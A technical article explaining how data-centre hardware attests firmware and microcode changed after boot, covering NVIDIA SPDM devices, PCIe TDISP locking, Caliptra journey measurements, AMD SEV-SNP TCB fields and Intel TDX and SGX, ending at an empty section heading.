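Finding out which features a product has can be difficult. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, five of the company's network products attest over SPDM 1.1: the NVLink6 switch chip, the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 adapters, and BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors. The December 2025 edition lists three capabilities: CERT_CAP (the device can supply certificates), CHAL_CAP (it can answer a challenge to prove its identity) and MEAS_CAP = 2 (it can sign measurements).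 The list does not include MEAS_FRESH_CAP.

The bit has existed since SPDM 1.0, so the older protocol version does not explain the omission. If the list is complete, the bit is 0 and NVIDIA does not promise new hashes without a reset. A 0 allows the devices to return old values but does not require it, so they might still recompute some or all of their measurements. If NVIDIA listed only the main capabilities, the bit could be 1.

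An owner can find out by sending GET_CAPABILITIES, a supported command, and reading the bit. If it is 0, the owner could change a measured setting that takes effect without a reset and see whether the hash changes. That would show how the device treats that one measurement.

The documented command list contains no command for opening a secure session, and according to Nelogal's *SPDM 1.3 and Beyond*, event notification arrived only with SPDM 1.3. A host that uses the documented commands therefore gets no SPDM events from these devices. It has to poll them for changes, and it may have to reset a working network card or switch to get fresh values.

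### How TDISP locks a device

A confidential virtual machine normally keeps devices out of its private memory and exchanges data with them through a shared area, which costs extra copying and encryption. TDISP lets the virtual machine check a device and then admit it to private memory. The protocol applies to a device interface, which can be a whole device or one of several slices that a device offers to different virtual machines. Each interface is in one of four states:

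| State | Configuration | Access to private memory |
|---|---|---|
| CONFIG_UNLOCKED | The host can change it | None |
| CONFIG_LOCKED | Fixed while the virtual machine checks the device | None yet |
| RUN | Still fixed | Allowed |
| ERROR | The lock has failed | Blocked |

The host sets up the interface while it is unlocked. The TEE security manager, trusted software on the host's platform, then locks the interface at the virtual machine's request. The virtual machine checks the device's certificates and measurements and a report on the interface's configuration. If it accepts them, the interface moves to RUN and can then read and write private memory.

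The virtual machine has to lock the device before checking it, because otherwise a malicious host could change the settings between the two steps. The device issues a nonce when it locks, and the request to start running has to include that nonce. If a host secretly unlocks the interface, reconfigures it and locks it again, the device issues a different nonce, and the original start request fails because it contains the old one.

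According to *PCI/TSM*, a series of proposed Linux patches, any change to a security-sensitive setting on a locked device moves the device to the error state. A host can therefore still change a locked setting, but the device then stops working with private data. Under the PCI Express standard, such changes include moving the address ranges the processor uses to reach the interface, switching off the interface's ability to access memory, and losing the encryption on the link. In the error state, the interface must protect any confidential data it still holds, and the virtual machine has to start again from the unlocked state before it can use the interface.

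A device may still accept firmware updates after its configuration is locked, so a virtual machine could approve firmware version 9 and be using version 10 an hour later. If the lock request sets the NO_FW_UPDATE flag, the device must refuse updates while the interface is locked or running. The interface report shows whether updates are allowed, so the virtual machine should read it before accepting the device.

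Setting NO_FW_UPDATE would stop the attacker in the earlier example from loading a signed but vulnerable version 6 over version 9 through the normal update mechanism. It would not stop an attacker from patching the running firmware in memory, which may leave every locked setting unchanged and the interface in RUN.

### Support in Linux and in devices

Linux support was incomplete in the first half of 2026. Linux 6.19 added common code for authenticating devices and encrypting PCI Express links. According to the *History log of /linux/drivers/pci/tsm.c*, the developers left the full process of assigning a device to a confidential virtual machine for the next phase.

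In February, *PCI/TSM* (Kardashevskiy, 2026), a separate patch series for AMD servers with the same heading, set out the remaining work in a four-phase plan: link encryption, locking and accepting a device, protected data transfers, and finally device attestation with certificates and measurements. Its patches dealt with the second phase. In April, a comparable series for Arm processors, *coco/TSM*, was in its fourth version but still a request for comments. It verifies digests of the device's certificate, measurements and interface report, and enables direct memory access only after attestation succeeds.

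A virtual machine that can lock a device but not yet check its measurements can prevent configuration changes, but it cannot confirm through the same process that the firmware was acceptable to begin with. Cloud companies can run modified kernels with more complete support, so a particular customer may be able to use features that the public Linux code lacks.

There is less public evidence about devices on sale. Since 2024, NVIDIA has advertised its Blackwell GPUs as supporting TEE-I/O, the industry's name for this kind of confidential device access. Buyers also need a processor, platform firmware and operating system that support it. Hardware did exist for developers. Kardashevskiy worked with several test devices and noted that one did not use protected register access for its main function.

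NVIDIA's list of SPDM commands for its network devices has none for opening a secure session. The cover letter of the first *PCI/TSM* series explains that such a session carries the messages that manage a device's interfaces, so the documented commands are not enough for TDISP. The devices may have other modes that the list omits.

### Patch the device or hold it still?

Suppose a cloud company has an urgent firmware fix for a network card, and a customer is one week into a three-week computation that uses the card. The company would prefer to install the fix now and let the customer measure the card again. If the card can update without a reset and recompute its hashes, the customer's verifier can match the new measurement to a reference value and let the work continue. The manufacturer has to publish that reference value promptly, or the verifier will reject a valid fix.

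The customer has reason to prefer a lock with NO_FW_UPDATE set, because re-measurement works only when the customer asks for it or the device supports change events. Between two requests, a dishonest operator could load vulnerable firmware, exploit it and restore the approved version. The lock blocks firmware updates for the whole computation, so the customer does not have to keep checking for that particular change.

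But the card would then run with a known flaw for two more weeks. If an attacker can exploit the flaw over the network, the lock protects the customer from a bad update but leaves the card open to a takeover. The problem is worse when several customers share a card and its firmware, because one customer's lock can delay the fix for all of them.

The customer cannot use the lock to block the fix. Confidential computing does not guarantee availability, so the company can always take the device away, update it and offer it again. The customer's private data should stay protected, but the computation loses its network card and may fail. Returning the device to service also takes work. *device core*, a proposed Linux patch, calls acceptance "a violent operation" because existing memory mappings do not survive it. Some devices need their driver to configure them before they can be locked again.

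For a computation that lasts a few hours, locking out updates is usually better. An urgent fix must wait until the work ends, but the lock protects the customer throughout, which occasional hashing cannot do. A service that runs for months should allow updates, re-measure the device and require a minimum security version. It can still use TDISP to lock the configuration and leave only the firmware open to change. For cases in between, the company and the customer could agree on a maximum lock period, such as seven days, after which the customer must release the device for any waiting fix.

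## How can a chip report firmware replaced without a reboot?

A chip can record both the hash of the firmware version it is running and a journey measurement, which is a cumulative hash of every version it has run since its last cold boot (a start from power-off). If an operator loads vulnerable firmware, exploits it and restores the approved version before anybody measures the device again, the journey measurement reveals the change, while the current hash shows only the approved version.

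Caliptra, the open-source root of trust, keeps both. Microsoft says it set up the project with AMD, Google and NVIDIA in 2022. CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware organisation, now publishes the specifications and wants chipmakers to build Caliptra unmodified into data-centre processors, GPUs, network cards and storage drives. Caliptra should take up less than a square millimetre of a large chip, and it has a microcontroller separate from the chip's other processors. Revision 2.1 of the main specification, *Caliptra*, describes how the design handles a hitless update, a firmware replacement that takes effect without rebooting the chip or machine.

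### Three layers of code and four registers

Caliptra starts in three stages. The code in its read-only memory (ROM) starts the first mutable code (FMC), a small program that measures and launches the runtime firmware. The runtime firmware handles requests from the rest of the chip and signs attestation reports. A hitless update, which doesn't require rebooting the chip, replaces only the runtime firmware.

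Measurements go into 32 hardware registers that work like the PCRs in a TPM. Four of them record Caliptra's own code:

| Register | What it records | Which code extends it | At a hitless update |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCR0 | Current FMC and security settings | ROM | Cleared, then extended |
| PCR1 | Journey of the FMC and security settings | ROM | Extended without clearing |
| PCR2 | Current runtime firmware and its manifest | FMC | Cleared, then extended |
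| PCR3 | Journey of the runtime firmware and its manifest | FMC | Extended without clearing |

The security settings include whether debugging is locked, whether rollback protection is on, and which of the manufacturer's keys signed the firmware.

### From load command to new certificate

Suppose a cloud company wants to replace version A of the runtime firmware with version C. The update goes through these steps:

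1. The chip puts the signed image into Caliptra's mailbox, a shared memory buffer, and sends a load command. Under CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v1.0*, the running firmware then locks the mailbox against further writes and resets Caliptra. The chip's other processors keep working.
2. The ROM reads a hardware register to determine why Caliptra restarted. For an update, it checks the whole image as it would at a cold boot. The image needs signatures from both the manufacturer and the device's owner. Each of them signs twice, once with a conventional algorithm and once with one that should withstand quantum computers.
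3. The ROM compares several values with copies that it saved at the last cold boot, and rejects the image if any of them differ.
4. The ROM clears PCR0, then extends both PCR0 and PCR1 with the security settings, the signing keys and the hash of the FMC.
5. The FMC extends PCR2 and PCR3 with the measurements of version C and its manifest.
6. The FMC combines its own secret with the hash of version C to derive a new secret and key pair for that version, as DICE requires. It then signs a certificate that contains the new public key and the hash.
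7. Version C starts and checks the data that version A left in memory.

The last step is necessary because Caliptra's working memory survives the reset. It holds measurements of other parts of the chip, which would otherwise be lost at every update. If an attacker had taken over version A, those records could be false or could contain malformed data meant to exploit version C, so the new firmware treats them as potentially malicious. Under the version 1.0 rules, it checks that the records have a valid structure and agree with the hardware registers. If a check fails, the firmware overwrites its attestation secret with zeroes, and every report it signs fails verification until the next cold boot.

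The firmware also disables attestation if a reset interrupted an operation, and CHIPS Alliance kept this rule in version 2.0. A badly timed reset can therefore leave a chip unable to attest until somebody reboots the machine, the interruption that a hitless update is supposed to avoid.

The company also has to write version C to permanent storage. Otherwise the next cold boot would bring back version A.

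### What the update cannot change

A hitless update must not change the owner's public key, the choice of manufacturer keys or the FMC. Because the keys stay the same, the parties who approved the firmware at cold boot must also approve its replacement.

The FMC has to stay the same because Caliptra's ROM creates the FMC's key from device secrets that are available only during a cold boot, and it erases the intermediate private keys as it goes. To certify a new FMC later, Caliptra would have to keep those private keys while it runs, which CHIPS Alliance rejects as a security vulnerability. If researchers find a serious flaw in the FMC, the operator has to reboot.

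CHIPS Alliance's documents differ on what happens when one of these values changes. In the main specification, the ROM "fails to boot". In the more precise *Caliptra* ROM specification, the ROM discards the new image, restarts the existing firmware and reports a non-fatal error. The main specification also lists a failed update as a non-fatal error, so the chip should normally keep running the old version.

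The version 1.0 rules forbid the FMC from extending either runtime register after a failed check, so an attacker could repeatedly try forged images without changing the runtime journey register, PCR3. The error register offers little help because software elsewhere on the chip can clear it. To detect failed attempts, a verifier needs a separate log of them.

### Two devices that both run version C

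Each time the FMC launches a version of the runtime firmware, it extends the journey measurement just as a TPM extends a PCR:

J(n) = SHA-384(J(n−1) ‖ m(n))

Here m(n) is the measurement of the nth version since cold boot, and J(0) is a string of 384 zero bits. Caliptra measures both the firmware and its manifest, but the formula uses one value for the pair to keep the example short.

Take two devices that both boot version A and end up running version C. The first goes directly from A to C, while the second runs version B in between. If a, b and c are the measurements of the three versions, the devices hold these values:

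| | Device 1 (A to C) | Device 2 (A to B to C) |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement at boot | SHA-384(0 ‖ a) | SHA-384(0 ‖ a) |
| Current measurement | SHA-384(0 ‖ c) | SHA-384(0 ‖ c) |
| Journey measurement | SHA-384(SHA-384(0 ‖ a) ‖ c) | SHA-384(SHA-384(SHA-384(0 ‖ a) ‖ b) ‖ c) |

A chip that kept only its boot and current measurements would give the same values in both cases. If the manufacturer discovered a month later that B was vulnerable, the company could not tell which of its devices had run B, so it would have to reboot all of them or accept the risk. The journey measurements differ between the two cases, so the company can use them to reboot only the affected devices.

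A firmware version can still matter after a hitless update replaces it, because the update does not reset the device. An attacker who exploited B could have changed settings or data in other parts of the chip, and C would inherit those changes. A cold boot clears both that volatile state and the journey.

The journey measurement also reveals whether an operator has replaced version 9 with a vulnerable version 6 and later restored version 9. The current measurement matches the reference value again, but the journey now contains 9, 6 and 9. Even reinstalling version 9 over itself changes the journey. Just after a cold boot, the current and journey measurements are equal because each is a single extension from zero. If they differ, at least one update has occurred since that boot.

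Caliptra can also refuse old firmware by using a minimum security version number stored in the chip's fuses. CHIPS Alliance requires room for a count of at least 64, but because fuses are limited, it expects manufacturers to raise the minimum sparingly. The protection can also be off if another component manages rollback. Many outdated versions may therefore remain loadable, and of the two mechanisms, only the journey helps with those.

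### How a verifier rules out version B

Suppose that B is known to be bad, while A and C are presumed good. A verifier wants proof that a device has not run B since its last cold boot. It sends a nonce and receives a chain of evidence:

| Evidence | Who or what signs it | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate for the device's identity key | The manufacturer or owner, in some cases through another device key | The device is genuine |
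| Certificate for the FMC's key | The identity key | The FMC matches a reference value |
| Certificate for the runtime firmware's key | The FMC's key | The device is running A or C, not B |
| Certificate for a reporting key, including the value of PCR3 | The runtime firmware's key | The journey value |
| Log of the versions loaded | No signature | The log reproduces PCR3 and does not contain B |
| Reply containing the nonce | The reporting key | The device signed after the request |

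The verifier has to identify the running firmware before it can trust the PCR3 value, because that firmware reads PCR3 and copies the value into the certificate. If B were running, it could certify a false value, but it could not conceal that it was running, because the FMC measures the runtime firmware and signs the certificate that identifies it. Once the verifier has established that A or C is running, it can accept the PCR3 value, replay the log through the formula and look for B.

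If B ran earlier, it could have falsified the measurements of other components that Caliptra keeps in working memory. Version C might then report those false values even if C itself works correctly. A device that has run B can therefore report its own firmware history accurately and still give unreliable evidence about the rest of the chip.

B could not have removed itself from PCR3, because between cold boots the register can only be extended. It also could not have altered A or C to misreport the register, because the ROM checks each image before that image runs. B could not have obtained C's key, which the FMC derives from a secret that it withholds from all runtime firmware. Anything B signed with its own key can be traced to a certificate that names B.

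A nonce provides stronger evidence in a Caliptra report than in an ordinary TPM report, where a device can put a new signature on a month-old hash. Caliptra lets software use the reporting key only while the measurements in the key's certificate match the current records. A valid reply therefore shows that, when Caliptra signed it, Caliptra had recorded no update since the measurements in the certificate, although something else could have changed.

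The whole argument depends on the ROM and the FMC, which make the entries in the journey. Two consultants from the security company NCC Group spent 30 person-days examining both of them and the runtime firmware, and the company confirmed in October 2023 that the developers had fixed every reported flaw (NCC Group, 2023). The review covered code from well before revision 2.1.

A journey through A and C is also reassuring only as long as nobody finds a serious flaw in either, so verifiers should keep old reports and logs. If A turns out to be vulnerable next year, they can use these records to find every device that reported running it, even those that have since rebooted and started new journeys.

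### Counting resets in other parts of the chip

A data-centre chip contains many components that run their own firmware, and each can restart or update independently. Caliptra keeps a journey measurement and a reboot counter for each component. Whenever the chip reports that a component has changed state, Caliptra adds one to that component's counter and extends its journey measurement.

The counter spares the operator from logging every reset. The verifier needs a log entry only when the firmware changes, as in this example from CHIPS Alliance, where A and B are two versions of a component's firmware:

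| Event | Reboot counter | Log entry | Version added to the journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold boot | 0 | (0, A) | A |
| Partial reset | 1 | None | A |
| Hitless update | 2 | (2, B) | B |
| Partial reset | 3 | None | B |
| Partial reset | 4 | None | B |

The verifier receives the two log entries and the final count of 4. The entries show that A was in use at counts 0 and 1, and B from count 2 onwards. The journey must therefore be [A, A, B, B, B], which the verifier calculates as

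SHA-384(SHA-384(SHA-384(SHA-384(SHA-384(0 ‖ a) ‖ a) ‖ b) ‖ b) ‖ b)

and compares with the value that Caliptra attests.

A false counter would not help an attacker. If the attacker changed the 4 to a 3, the verifier would calculate [A, A, B, B] and get a different hash. The comparison would also fail if the component had loaded another version at count 3 without a log entry, as long as the chip had reported that load to Caliptra.

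### Who tells Caliptra about a change?

That proviso is the main weakness of the design. In Caliptra's simpler configuration, called passive mode, the chip's own firmware hashes each image and sends the result to Caliptra with a "stash measurement" command. The command contains a short label, a 48-byte hash and a security version number, but not the firmware itself, so Caliptra cannot compare the hash with the code that the component runs. If an attacker controls the loader, the loader can install B and send the hash of A, or send nothing, and the journey will be internally consistent but wrong.

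CHIPS Alliance acknowledges the problem in its table of threats, where the row for boot measurements lists two attacks. An attacker could alter measurements on their way to Caliptra or make the chip send manipulated ones. This is the only row in the table with no mitigation listed. The blank may be an oversight in an early draft, since the document still contains notes about unfinished sections. But it also fits passive mode, where the chipmaker is responsible for hashing the right code at the right time.

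Before Caliptra's runtime firmware starts, its ROM can store up to eight measurements. A ninth causes a fatal error, and the chip must disable attestation until the next cold boot. This prevents the chip from dropping the extra measurements and presenting the rest as a complete record.

The newer subsystem mode relies less on the chip to report its firmware accurately. It adds a companion processor, the Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU), which runs chip-specific firmware. CHIPS Alliance's *Reference ROM Specification* describes how the MCU requests its own hitless update by sending Caliptra an ACTIVATE_FIRMWARE command, after which Caliptra resets the MCU. Caliptra hashes the new image itself, checks the hash against a signed manifest, and copies the image into memory that the MCU cannot access until Caliptra releases it, so a compromised MCU can no longer install one image and report the hash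 of another.

This procedure has a small TOCTOU gap of its own. In the main specification, Caliptra hashes the image in a staging area, then waits for the activation command before copying it into the MCU's memory. If other software could write to the staging area during the wait, Caliptra might approve one image and install another. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v2.1* refers to a "reload/verify" step during hitless activation, which suggests Caliptra checks the image again after copying it. A chipmaker could also close the gap by making the staging area read-only during the wait.

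For components beyond the MCU, Caliptra still hashes and approves the images, but the MCU distributes them. Chipmakers can add circuitry that keeps a component from running until Caliptra approves its image. Because these components are outside the Caliptra subsystem, CHIPS Alliance only makes recommendations about this circuitry. A buyer therefore has to ask which components the chip blocks until Caliptra approves their images, and which only report their own measurements.

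### Keeping the log

Like a TPM's event log, the log behind a journey measurement needs no protection against tampering. It must be preserved, however, and Caliptra does not guarantee this. In the version 1.0 firmware, Caliptra's internal log is lost at every cold boot and hitless update. CHIPS Alliance advises callers to save a copy before they start an update. The main specification does not specify the log's format.

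If the log is lost, a verifier may be able to reconstruct the sequence in which Caliptra's own firmware versions were loaded by trial and error. With ten published versions and at most five loads since cold boot, there are 111,110 possible sequences, which an ordinary computer could test almost instantly. This works only if the verifier has the measurements of every version and manifest involved. It is of little use for components whose measurements include configuration data that the verifier has never seen.

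An operator who wants to conceal version B can delete the log, so a verifier should treat a missing log as a failed check unless it can recover the sequence some other way.

### Secrets that depend on the journey

Many servers seal secrets such as disk-encryption keys, meaning a security chip releases them only if the machine is in an approved state. Caliptra does not seal secrets itself, but a TPM can hold a secret and release it only if Caliptra lets the host use a particular reporting key. Caliptra derives that key from the journeys it has recorded, so the key changes whenever a journey does.

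This causes a problem at the next power cycle. Suppose a server boots with processor microcode A, then updates to B and later to C without rebooting. Its reporting key depends on the journey [A, B, C]. The operator has also written C to permanent storage, so the next cold boot loads C directly and the journey is just [C]. The server runs the same microcode as before, but its reporting key is different, so the TPM does not release the secret.

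To avoid this, the server can have Caliptra calculate the public key that would result from the journey [C], then reseal the secret in the TPM under a condition that key can satisfy. It must do both before it powers down. If the power fails before then, the secret stays locked, so the operator needs a backup or a separate recovery key.

Caliptra firmware cannot predict the key that a different version of itself will have after a reboot, because one version has no access to another's secret. If a new Caliptra image is waiting in storage, the operator has to install it as a hitless update before it can predict its own post-reboot key.

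Sealing to the current version alone would avoid most of this work, but it would release the secret to a server that had run a vulnerable version an hour earlier. Caliptra's compromise is a key ladder based on security version numbers instead of individual versions. Each number has its own key, and a one-way function turns the key for one number into the key for the number below it. Firmware can therefore calculate the keys for its own number and all lower ones, but not higher ones.

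At every hitless update, the ROM adjusts the ladder to the lowest security version that has run since cold boot. If a device boots firmware with security version 9 and then loads firmware with security version 6, the ROM applies the one-way function three more times. If the operator goes back to version 9, the ladder stays where it is, and secrets tied to version 9 remain unavailable until the next cold boot. The device enforces this without a verifier inspecting a log. Updates and reboots cause no lockout as long as the security version does not fall. The drawback is that flawed firmware and sound firmware with the same security version have the same effect on the ladder.

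### Changes that bypass the loader

A journey measurement records only the versions that a device has loaded, so it misses firmware that an attacker alters in memory afterwards.

Caliptra partly protects its own code against this. According to CHIPS Alliance, the ROM locks Caliptra's instruction memory after each reset, so an attacker who exploits the runtime firmware cannot simply overwrite its instructions. The attacker might still hijack the existing code by changing data or return addresses. CHIPS Alliance includes these attacks in its threat table and relies on control-flow checks and code audits to stop them, but PCR3 does not reveal an attack that succeeds.

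Other components may have no such lock. Suppose an attacker patches version A of a component's firmware in memory, uses the patched firmware to copy data for an hour, and then triggers a partial reset that reloads the original. Caliptra increments the reboot counter and extends the journey from [A] to [A, A], exactly as it would after a harmless restart.

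## How do server processors report microcode and security firmware loaded after boot?

Server processors mostly report security version numbers, which the manufacturer assigns, instead of hashes of the loaded code. Reports from AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX give one number for the version running when a virtual machine started and another for the current version, so a verifier can tell if the host has updated since. Intel's older SGX has only one number, and until recently a reboot was the only way to change it.

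### Microcode and late loading

Microcode is low-level code inside a processor that determines how it carries out a program's instructions. Manufacturers publish microcode patches to fix bugs and security flaws. The processor keeps a patch in internal memory that is erased when the power goes off, so the machine has to load the patch again at every boot. The BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine, usually loads the copy in its flash storage. The operating system can then load a newer patch early in its startup.

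Late loading means applying a patch to a system that is already running programs. *The Linux Microcode Loader* (Yu, Petkov and Raj) mentions long-running systems that should not reboot as one use for it.

Late loading can break software. Raj (2023, *x86/microcode/intel*) says that users generally cannot tell whether a new patch removes a feature that the old one provided, and proposes storing a minimum revision in the header of each Intel patch. Gleixner added a kernel option that can abort the load if the running microcode is too old for a safe change. Petkov notes that AMD does not release patches for late loading if they change features visible to software. These precautions protect running programs but give a remote verifier no evidence of what the host loaded.

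Confidential virtual machines also depend on security firmware that is separate from the microcode. On AMD servers this firmware runs on the security processor, while on Intel servers it is the TDX module, which runs on the main processor in a protected mode. Cloud companies want to update this firmware while customers' virtual machines keep running, as Kalra and Kaplan explain in *Supporting SEV firmware hotload in KVM*.

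### Four versions in one AMD report

AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) defines an eight-byte value called TCB_VERSION. TCB stands for trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure would break the security claim. On the Milan and Genoa generations of EPYC processors, the value contains version numbers for four components: the security processor's bootloader, its operating system, the SNP firmware that manages confidential virtual machines, and the microcode. The later Turin generation adds a fifth component.

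AMD defines the microcode number as the lowest current patch level of all cores. A late load should therefore raise this number, but only once every core has the new patch.

An attestation report contains four of these values:

| Field | What it describes | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| LAUNCH_TCB | The versions running when the virtual machine started, or when this server imported it from another | Never, while the virtual machine stays on this server |
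| CURRENT_TCB | The versions loaded now | At every update |
| COMMITTED_TCB | The versions below which the host can no longer go back | When the host commits an update |
| REPORTED_TCB | The versions used to derive the key that signed the report | When the host commits an update or sets the value itself |

To update the SNP firmware, the host passes a new image to the security processor with the DOWNLOAD_FIRMWARE_EX command. The security processor checks the image's signature and determines whether the new firmware can take over directly from the running version. It then installs the image without stopping any SEV-SNP virtual machines.

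At first the update is provisional. If the new firmware causes problems, the host can reinstall the last committed version, but no other older version. To commit the update, the host sends SNP_COMMIT, which keeps the update in place until the next reboot and rules out a return to the old version. The host can also install and commit an update in one step.

In the following invented example, a server starts with SNP firmware at security version 10 and updates to version 11. The other components stay the same, so the table shows only the SNP number from each field.

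| Stage | LAUNCH_TCB | CURRENT_TCB | COMMITTED_TCB | REPORTED_TCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The virtual machine starts | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2. The host installs version 11 provisionally | 10 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| 3. The host commits version 11 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 4. The host sets the reported version back to 10 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| 5. The host removes that setting and the customer starts a new virtual machine | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

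A host might go through stage 4 for an innocent reason. Each version has its own signing key, and customers may need time to fetch the certificate for the new key. The SNP_CONFIG command lets the host keep using the old key until they have that certificate.

### What a verifier should require

A verifier should begin with REPORTED_TCB because the signing key depends on it. The security processor derives that key from secrets in the chip and a TCB_VERSION. Suppose firmware version 11 fixes a serious flaw in version 10. Firmware at version 11 can compute the keys for version 11 and earlier, but firmware at version 10 cannot compute the key for version 11.

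An attacker who had taken over version 10 could therefore write "11" in every field of a report, but could sign it only with a key for version 10 or lower. The verifier should reject any report signed with such a key, including the one from stage 4. That server is running version 11, but the verifier cannot distinguish its report from a forgery.

CURRENT_TCB must also be at least 11, or the flawed firmware is still running. COMMITTED_TCB must be at least 11 so that the host cannot return to version 10 after the report is signed. Most attestation evidence describes only the past or the moment of signing, but COMMITTED_TCB also limits what the host can do between the signing of the report and its use.

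Whether LAUNCH_TCB must be 11 depends on the flaw. If the flaw let the host tamper with virtual machines or read their memory, a virtual machine that started under version 10 might already be compromised, and updating the firmware would not repair the damage. The customer should then insist on a new virtual machine, as in stage 5. If the flaw could only crash the server, the report from stage 3 would be good enough.

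A verifier has to compare the components of TCB_VERSION one by one. Microcode occupies the most significant byte, so if a verifier compared two values as ordinary 64-bit numbers, a higher microcode level could hide outdated SNP firmware.

Even four fields do not record every firmware version a virtual machine has run under. *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, by the confidential-computing company Edgeless Systems, describes LAUNCH_TCB as the lowest version under which the virtual machine has ever run. That is usually correct, but AMD's rollback rule seems to allow an exception. If a virtual machine starts while version 11 is still provisional, the host can go back to version 10, run the machine under the flawed firmware for a day, then install version 11 again and commit it. All four fields would then show 11, whereas a journey measurement would have recorded the rollback.

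The verifier can prevent this by requesting a report and releasing secrets only if COMMITTED_TCB is already 11. The host then cannot return to version 10 while the virtual machine is running.

### Fixes and settings that the versions do not cover

Loading fixed firmware does not always finish the repair, because tables that the old firmware set up may still be in memory, and the new firmware may have to check or rebuild them. AMD added a command called SNP_VERIFY_MITIGATION for this purpose in revision 1.58 of its specification. As Sampat explains in *Introduce SNP_VERIFY_MITIGATION command*, a host can use it after a live update to check which fixes the firmware supports and which it has verified, and to start the process for a particular fix.

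The results also reach remote verifiers. According to the release notes in NewReleases' *github google/go-sev-guest v0.14.0*, the same revision adds two fields to the attestation report, LAUNCH_MIT_VECTOR and CURRENT_MIT_VECTOR, in which each bit represents one mitigation. AMD publishes the meaning of the bits in its security bulletins, so verifiers have to update their policies as new bulletins appear.

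Other late changes may not affect any of these fields. Kalra (2025) describes AMD's Seamless Firmware Servicing, which can change register settings and the firmware of several small processors on the chip without a reset. TCB_VERSION has no component for register settings or for most of those processors. Two reports could therefore have identical version fields even if the host changed a setting between them.

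Reference values also have to allow for live updates. The Internet Engineering Task Force's draft *CoRIM-SEV* (2024) proposes a common format for these values, which includes both the installed and the committed firmware version for this reason.

### Replacing Intel's TDX module

The TDX module manages confidential virtual machines on Intel servers and prevents the host from accessing their memory. The BIOS normally loads it from flash at boot. That copy may be out of date if the BIOS is old or the server has been running a long time. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, the kernel can therefore replace the module in memory. The new module lasts only until the next reboot, when the BIOS loads the copy in flash again.

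A separate loader replaces the old module with the new one. The old module first saves its records of the running virtual machines in a block of handoff data and shuts down. The new module then starts on each processor core and restores the records, as Gao (2026) describes in one of the Linux patches. The replacement should have almost no effect visible to the virtual machines, and the kernel documentation treats any other visible effect as a bug in the module.

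Intel restricts these updates to small version changes. Module versions have three parts, and *Runtime TDX module update support* (2026), the patch series that adds the feature to Linux, allows only updates that change the last part. Version 1.5.6 could become 1.5.7, but not 1.6.0. Each release also specifies the oldest module version it can replace. The number of updates between reboots is also limited, apparently because the module keeps a log that can fill up.

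A TDX report has two fields for the module's security version. TEE_TCB_SVN holds the version from the virtual machine's launch, and TEE_TCB_SVN_2 holds the current version. If a virtual machine starts under version 5 and the host updates to 6 and later to 7, the fields contain 5 and 7, with no record that version 6 ran in between.

A verifier should check TEE_TCB_SVN_2 to find out whether the current module has a fix for a flaw. If the flaw could have let the host compromise the virtual machine before the update, the verifier should also check TEE_TCB_SVN and require a new launch if that value is too low.

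The timing of an update can also affect the hash of the virtual machine itself. The host builds a virtual machine in steps, and the module hashes the machine's initial contents during the build. If the host replaces the module before the build is complete, the final hash may be wrong. In October 2025, Intel engineer Elena Reshetova confirmed in an exchange quoted by Hansen (2025) that Intel had not fixed this, because the unfinished hash depends on the internal state of a cryptography library. A wrong hash should not match any reference value, so a verifier would probably reject a legitimate virtual machine. Hosts can avoid the problem by waiting until no build is in progress.

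### Why SGX kept reporting the old version

An SGX report describes a single protected program, called an enclave, and contains a security version, CPUSVN, that reflects the processor's microcode. According to the patch series *Support microcode updates affecting SGX* (2022), CPUSVN is a snapshot of the microcode versions of all CPUs in the system, which the processor records when the kernel first uses SGX and locks until the next reboot.

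Suppose a server boots with flawed microcode and the operator loads a fixed version a week later. The processor now runs the fixed version, but every enclave still attests to the flawed one. A service that withholds decryption keys from vulnerable machines will keep refusing this server. An Intel support page describes a similar case, in which a customer updated the microcode through the operating system and still received GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE from Intel's attestation service. Intel explained that SGX fixes need microcode loaded from the BIOS.

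The error is at least on the safe side. Intel locked the value because an attacker may have compromised an enclave before the operator loaded the fix. If CPUSVN rose after a late load, that enclave could pass as one that had only ever run on fixed microcode. SEV-SNP and TDX handle this by reporting the launch version separately. SGX reports only one number, which after a late load cannot match both the version the enclave started on and the version now running.

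Intel's solution is a new instruction, EUPDATESVN, which updates CPUSVN to match the loaded microcode. It works only when no enclave is using SGX memory. Reshetova explains in *x86/sgx* that this requirement ensures no compromised enclave survives the update and lets the processor generate new cryptographic keys. Because all enclaves then start after the update, one version number is again enough to describe them.

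Linux runs the instruction automatically whenever SGX goes from having no users to having one. After loading new microcode, an operator therefore has to stop every enclave on the server and then start one to update CPUSVN. Reshetova (2025) presents this as an improvement for cloud companies, which previously had to reboot the whole machine. But CPUSVN will never change on a server that always has at least one enclave running.

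### Linux support in 2026

Kernel support for Intel's mechanisms was further along than for AMD's live updates. Maintainers had already accepted support for EUPDATESVN, and in June 2026 they accepted *Document TDX module update*, which describes how to replace the TDX module.

On AMD servers, Linux could already commit firmware and set the reported version, according to *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*. Linux still lacked the command that installs new SNP firmware while virtual machines are running. Andersen (2026) posted code for it at the end of April as a request for comments, and wrote in the cover letter that he was still looking for the best way to fix a known problem. His version leaves new firmware provisional until the administrator's software commits it. The kernel documentation already described the interface for checking mitigations, in *sysfs firmware sev vulnerabilities*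 (2026).

| | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | Intel SGX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version at launch | LAUNCH_TCB | TEE_TCB_SVN | No separate field |
| Version now | CURRENT_TCB | TEE_TCB_SVN_2 | CPUSVN, if EUPDATESVN has run since the last microcode load |
| What has to stop for an update | Virtual machines using older forms of SEV | Nothing, but the host should not be building a virtual machine | Every enclave |
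| Linux support | Proposed in April 2026 | Documentation accepted in June 2026 | Accepted |

### EntrySign and the limits of a version number

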